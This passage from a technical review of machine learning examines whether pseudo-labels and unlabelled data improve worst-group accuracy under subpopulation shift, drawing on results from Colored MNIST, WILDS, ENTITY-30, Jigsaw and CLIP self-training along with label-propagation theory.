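An example can lack its class label, which is the answer the model has to predict, or its group label, which records the group it belongs to. Papers on worst-group accuracy often use "unlabelled" for data that lacks only group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), for example, uses a small set with group labels to reweight a larger set that has only class labels. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) starts with recordings that have emotion labels, uses a pretrained model to guess each speaker's gender, and then reweights the groups. This reduced the gap between genders in how often the model recognised an emotion by 28.78% relative to ERM. Such methods help a developer who can't tell which examples belong to the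 weak group, which is a different problem from having a group without class labels.

In Waterbirds, a group is a combination of bird type and background, so knowing that an image belongs to "waterbirds on land" reveals its label. Data from a known group can be unlabelled only if the group is defined without the label, for example by the hospital that took a scan or the identity that a comment mentions. In their usual form, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI therefore can't test whether pseudo-labels help a known group with no labels.

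### Digits with one group's labels withheld

Awasthi and colleagues tested their pseudo-labelling algorithm on Colored MNIST, a set of red and blue handwritten digits. Its three groups contain different digits and differ in how strongly colour correlates with the label. They hid a share α of the labels in group 0 and 1% of those in the other two groups. The baselines, ERM and group DRO, trained only on the examples that were still labelled. The algorithm did about as well as group DRO for small α and better than it for larger α.

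This is the pattern to hope for, since pseudo-labels should matter more as real labels become scarcer. But the groups are artificial and differ in a simple way. A model that relies on colour can label another group's digits correctly only if colour has the same relationship to the label in that group. Real hospitals differ in many ways, and Awasthi and colleagues call for extensive experiments on real data.

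### Eight datasets with real groups

The largest test of unlabelled data on real groups dates from 2021. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets in which the groups are hospitals, regions, cameras, reviewers and the like. They compared ERM on the labelled data with three kinds of method:

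- Pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update the pseudo-labels in every training step. Noisy Student first trains a teacher fully on the real labels, and only then uses it to label the rest for a student.
- Pretraining. SwAV learns to put altered copies of the same image into the same cluster, and masked language modelling learns to fill in missing words. Ordinary training on the labelled data follows.
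- Feature matching. CORAL and DANN penalise a network if its internal features differ between the labelled and unlabelled data.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for four of the datasets. The FMoW task is to recognise land use in satellite images taken after the labelled ones. The Camelyon17 task is to find tumours in tissue from a new hospital. The Amazon column gives the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

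| | FMoW, worst region | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, 10th percentile | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.8 | 66.6 | 54.2 | 82.0 |
| Pseudo-Label | 33.7 | 66.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| FixMatch | 32.1 | – | – | 71.0 |
| Noisy Student | 37.8 | – | – | 86.7 |
| SwAV | 36.3 | – | – | 91.4 |
| Masked language modelling | – | 65.7 | 53.9 | – |
| ERM with the missing labels restored | 58.7 | 69.4 | 56.4 | – |

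On FMoW, Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region by 3.0 points. Restoring the missing labels raised it by 23.9 points, so the pseudo-labels provided only about an eighth of the benefit of real ones. The last row also shows that the network wasn't the main obstacle, since in terms of loss OPT is at most 0.41 here and the best method with unlabelled data reached 0.62.

On CivilComments and Amazon, even the real labels added less than three points, so a lack of labels was not the main reason for poor results in the weak groups. Pseudo-Label's lead of 0.3 points on CivilComments is well within the variation between runs. The unlabelled comments also came as a single pool, with no record of the identities they mention, so no method could use them to target the worst group.

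The clearest success was on Camelyon17, where SwAV's accuracy at the new hospital was close to its 92.3% on data like its training data, whereas ERM's fell from 90.6% to 82.0%. The hospitals use different scanners and stains but define a tumour in the same way, so the result fits the assumption of a shared labelling rule. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch did much worse than ERM on the same data. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels throughout training may be harmful, because Noisy Student, which takes its pseudo-labels from a fully trained teacher, did better.

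Feature matching also did worse than ERM on Camelyon17 and FMoW, possibly because making two groups' inputs look alike can increase λ, as reweighting them can. No method beat ERM on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in photographs from new cameras. Every method did worse than ERM on PovertyMap, where the task is to predict wealth from satellite images.

The benchmark didn't include semi-supervised group DRO. The methods it compared use unlabelled data to improve a model in general, without giving more weight to the groups where the model does badly.

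### Later results on the same datasets

Much of the later improvement on the image datasets comes from augmentations, which are altered copies of images used in training. *Connect Later* (2024) pretrains on unlabelled images, then fine-tunes with augmentations based on the known differences between groups. On Camelyon17, it beat the best earlier accuracy at the new hospital by 1.1%. On iWildCam, it did 6.8% better than pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.9% better than training on the labelled data with the same augmentations.

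So on iWildCam most of the gain came from the augmentations, not from the unlabelled images. Other results support this. In *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning raised Camelyon17 accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%, but the iWildCam score only from 30.4 to 31.2. In *ExPLoRA* (2024), pretraining on the iWildCam training images worked better than pretraining on the extra unlabelled ones. Each augmentation also relies on an assumption about the labelling rule. Changing the colour of a tissue image, for example, makes sense only if the stain is irrelevant to whether the tissue is a tumour.

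Choosing between models is also difficult. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled data from groups outside the training set, but a developer may not have such data. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) shows how model selection can fail without it, in an experiment with three labelled Camelyon17 hospitals and one unlabelled one. The validation loss at the labelled hospitals kept falling until the eighth and last pass through the data, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have selected the final one, which had overfitted to features of those hospitals.

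Worst-group accuracy can be hard to measure even with labels. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports worst-region accuracy on FMoW but not worst-camera accuracy on iWildCam, because some cameras have only a few test images.

### Passing labels between similar inputs

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains when pseudo-labels can work even though two groups have no inputs in common, as when group 1's dogs are all poodles and group 2's are all Labradors. Coverage fails completely in this case. Cai and colleagues instead assume that the data consists of subpopulations that each extend across both groups, and that all inputs in a subpopulation have the same correct class.

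They also assume expansion, which means that no part of a subpopulation is isolated from the rest. Two inputs are neighbours if an altered copy of one could also be an altered copy of the other. Expansion by a factor c means that if we take any part making up at most half of a subpopulation and add its neighbours, the result is at least c times as large as the original part or fills the whole subpopulation.

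Suppose c is 1.5 and a model misclassifies 20% of a subpopulation. Those inputs and their neighbours make up at least 30% of it, so at least 10% of the subpopulation is classified correctly but has a misclassified neighbour. Two neighbours share an altered copy, and the model can give that copy only one class, so its answer for the copy must differ from its answer for one of the originals. A model that rarely changes its answer when an input is altered can't have many such pairs. It has to give nearly all of a subpopulation the same class, and the labels from group 1 show which class that should be.

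The learner starts with a teacher trained on group 1. It then looks for the model that agrees most often with the teacher on group 1, among those whose answer changes under alteration on at most a share μ of inputs. The true rule must meet this limit too. Let γ be the margin by which the teacher favours the right class in every subpopulation of group 1, and let r limit how much more common a subpopulation can be in group 2. The error on group 2 is then at most

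max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

For c = 2, r = 2, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.001, the bound is 9.6%. If the two parts of a subpopulation are only loosely connected and c is 1.1, the bound rises to 67%. The bound doesn't include the teacher's accuracy on group 2, so it holds even if the teacher is wrong about every Labrador.

In the earlier example with interleaved odd and even inputs, assuming that neighbours share a label would exclude the world where all the even inputs are labelled 1. Unlabelled data is useful under this assumption because it shows which inputs are connected. Label propagation still requires both groups to share a labelling rule.

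Cai and colleagues tested the idea on ENTITY-30, an image dataset in which both groups have the same broad classes but different subclasses. Training only on group 1's labels gave 56.7% accuracy on group 2. The better of two feature-matching methods reached 64.0%, and FixMatch reached 72.6%. All the networks started from SwAV features, which already place similar images close together. FixMatch didn't start from such features in the WILDS tests, which may partly explain its poor results there.

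*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. Across eight datasets, combining self-training on pseudo-labels with contrastive pretraining, a family of methods that includes SwAV, gave 3–8% higher accuracy than either alone. The combination had no such advantage when the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution.

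The theorem and the ENTITY-30 experiment both concern average error on group 2, so neither shows that error is low on the worst subpopulation. Cai and colleagues note that their proof allows some subpopulations to be entirely mislabelled. With a bound of 9.6%, the model could misclassify every example in a subpopulation that makes up 5% of group 2.

### Which groups gain from pseudo-labels

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measure how much each group gains from semi-supervised learning with a benefit ratio, which is the gain in accuracy from adding unlabelled data divided by the gain from adding the same data with its real labels. The worst region in FMoW would have a ratio of about an eighth. A ratio of 1 means that pseudo-labels were as good as real ones, and a negative ratio means that they lowered the group's accuracy.

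They compare upper bounds on a group's error with and without pseudo-labels to explain why the ratios differ. If the group has n labelled examples and N examples in total, the estimated benefit ratio is

1 − η / (√(2 log(4/δ)/n) − √(2 log(4/δ)/N))

where η is the share of wrong labels after pseudo-labelling, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The denominator is the benefit of having more data. With 100 labels, 10,000 examples in total and 95% confidence, it is 0.27. A group with 5% wrong labels then has an estimated ratio of 0.81, compared with 0.25 at 20% and −0.13 at 30%. These figures come from bounds, so they illustrate the tendency but don't predict the gain in any particular case.

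In experiments on images and text, groups that started with higher accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, even when all groups were the same size. One test used Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, divided into eight groups by the race a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. The table gives the benefit ratios in per cent.

| Training data | Groups that got worse | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Standard deviation |
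|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 | −14 | 29 | 19 |
| 400 labels, labelled data balanced | 2 | −11 | 34 | 17 |
| 400 labels, all data balanced | 1 | −7 | 41 | 15 |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 0 | 4 | 25 | 8 |

Balancing reduced the number of groups that lost accuracy but also changed which groups benefited. When Zhu and colleagues balanced all the data, the ratio fell from 22% to 0% for toxic comments that mention Black people, and from 29% to −7% for non-toxic comments that mention white people. Adding 400 labels then roughly halved the spread. Zhu and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and the ratios are sensitive to small changes in accuracy. If real labels would raise a group's accuracy by only two points, a half-point change moves its ratio by 25 percentage points.

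Accepting only confident pseudo-labels can add to the imbalance between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90% of one passes the confidence threshold but 20% of the other. The harder group then supplies 18% of the pseudo-labelled examples. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern among classes of sky photographs. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct, but they included too many clear skies and too few mixed ones, and accuracy averaged over the classes didn't consistently improve.

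*MAST* (2026), which trains detectors on wildlife recordings from different sites, describes self-training as approximate distributionally robust optimisation. Its analysis shows that the effective training data become more like the unlabelled data as pseudo-labels become more accurate and cover more examples. The sky photographs show that pseudo-labels can be highly accurate and still cover the difficult cases poorly. Self-training also differs from group DRO in the kind of robustness it seeks, because it aims to match one target distribution rather than protect the worst part of it.

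One remedy is to control how many pseudo-labels each class supplies. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) tried this for classifying faces by gender. The method improved both accuracy and fairness when the unlabelled photographs were balanced or only moderately biased. However, choosing equal numbers of pseudo-labels doesn't correct the wrong ones. For East Asian faces, the original model's errors combined with bias in the data, and balancing widened the accuracy gap between women and men.

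### Pretrained models as labellers

A developer can also get pseudo-labels from a model trained on other data. Menghini, Delworth and Bach (2023), in *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP*, used CLIP, which matches images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". They took the images that CLIP matched best to each class, trained a small set of parameters on them and used the improved model to label the images again, with more images in each round.

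This reversed the pattern that Zhu and colleagues had found. Across six tasks with no real labels, accuracy rose by an average of 22.85 points in the classes where CLIP had been weak and fell by 0.3 points where it had been strong. Training a simple classifier on CLIP's features in the same way raised accuracy by 14.42 points in the weak classes but lowered it by 9.39 in the strong ones.

These results are for classes, and a method can improve accuracy on every class but still do badly on one hospital or region. Taking the same number of images per class also becomes a strong assumption when the method labels the whole dataset, because real classes are rarely equally common. The labeller has to be reasonably accurate to begin with. Without any real labels, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 70.6% on satellite images, but on aircraft models it fell from CLIP's initial 17.6% to 15.2%.

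A pretrained labeller removes the need to find a suitable source group, but the developer still has to know how often the labeller is wrong in each group. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) describes doubly robust self-training, which uses labelled examples to correct the loss for errors in the pseudo-labels. The result is close to training with real labels for every example when the pseudo-labels are accurate, and approaches training on the labelled examples alone when they are poor.

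*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) used simulated data with two groups to test a method for handling inaccurate pseudo-labels. Only group B's pseudo-labels were biased. When the group indicator was available, the method matched or beat every alternative at all levels of bias, and its advantage grew with the bias. Any such correction needs some real labels from group B.

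A developer could also use those labels to measure the transfer gap, which none of these experiments on real groups reports. FMoW would be a good place to start, because researchers can restore the labels of its "unlabelled" images and then measure the gap between each pair of regions. This would help show whether pseudo-labels did so little for the worst region because no other region was a suitable source, or because the methods pooled all the regions without searching for one.
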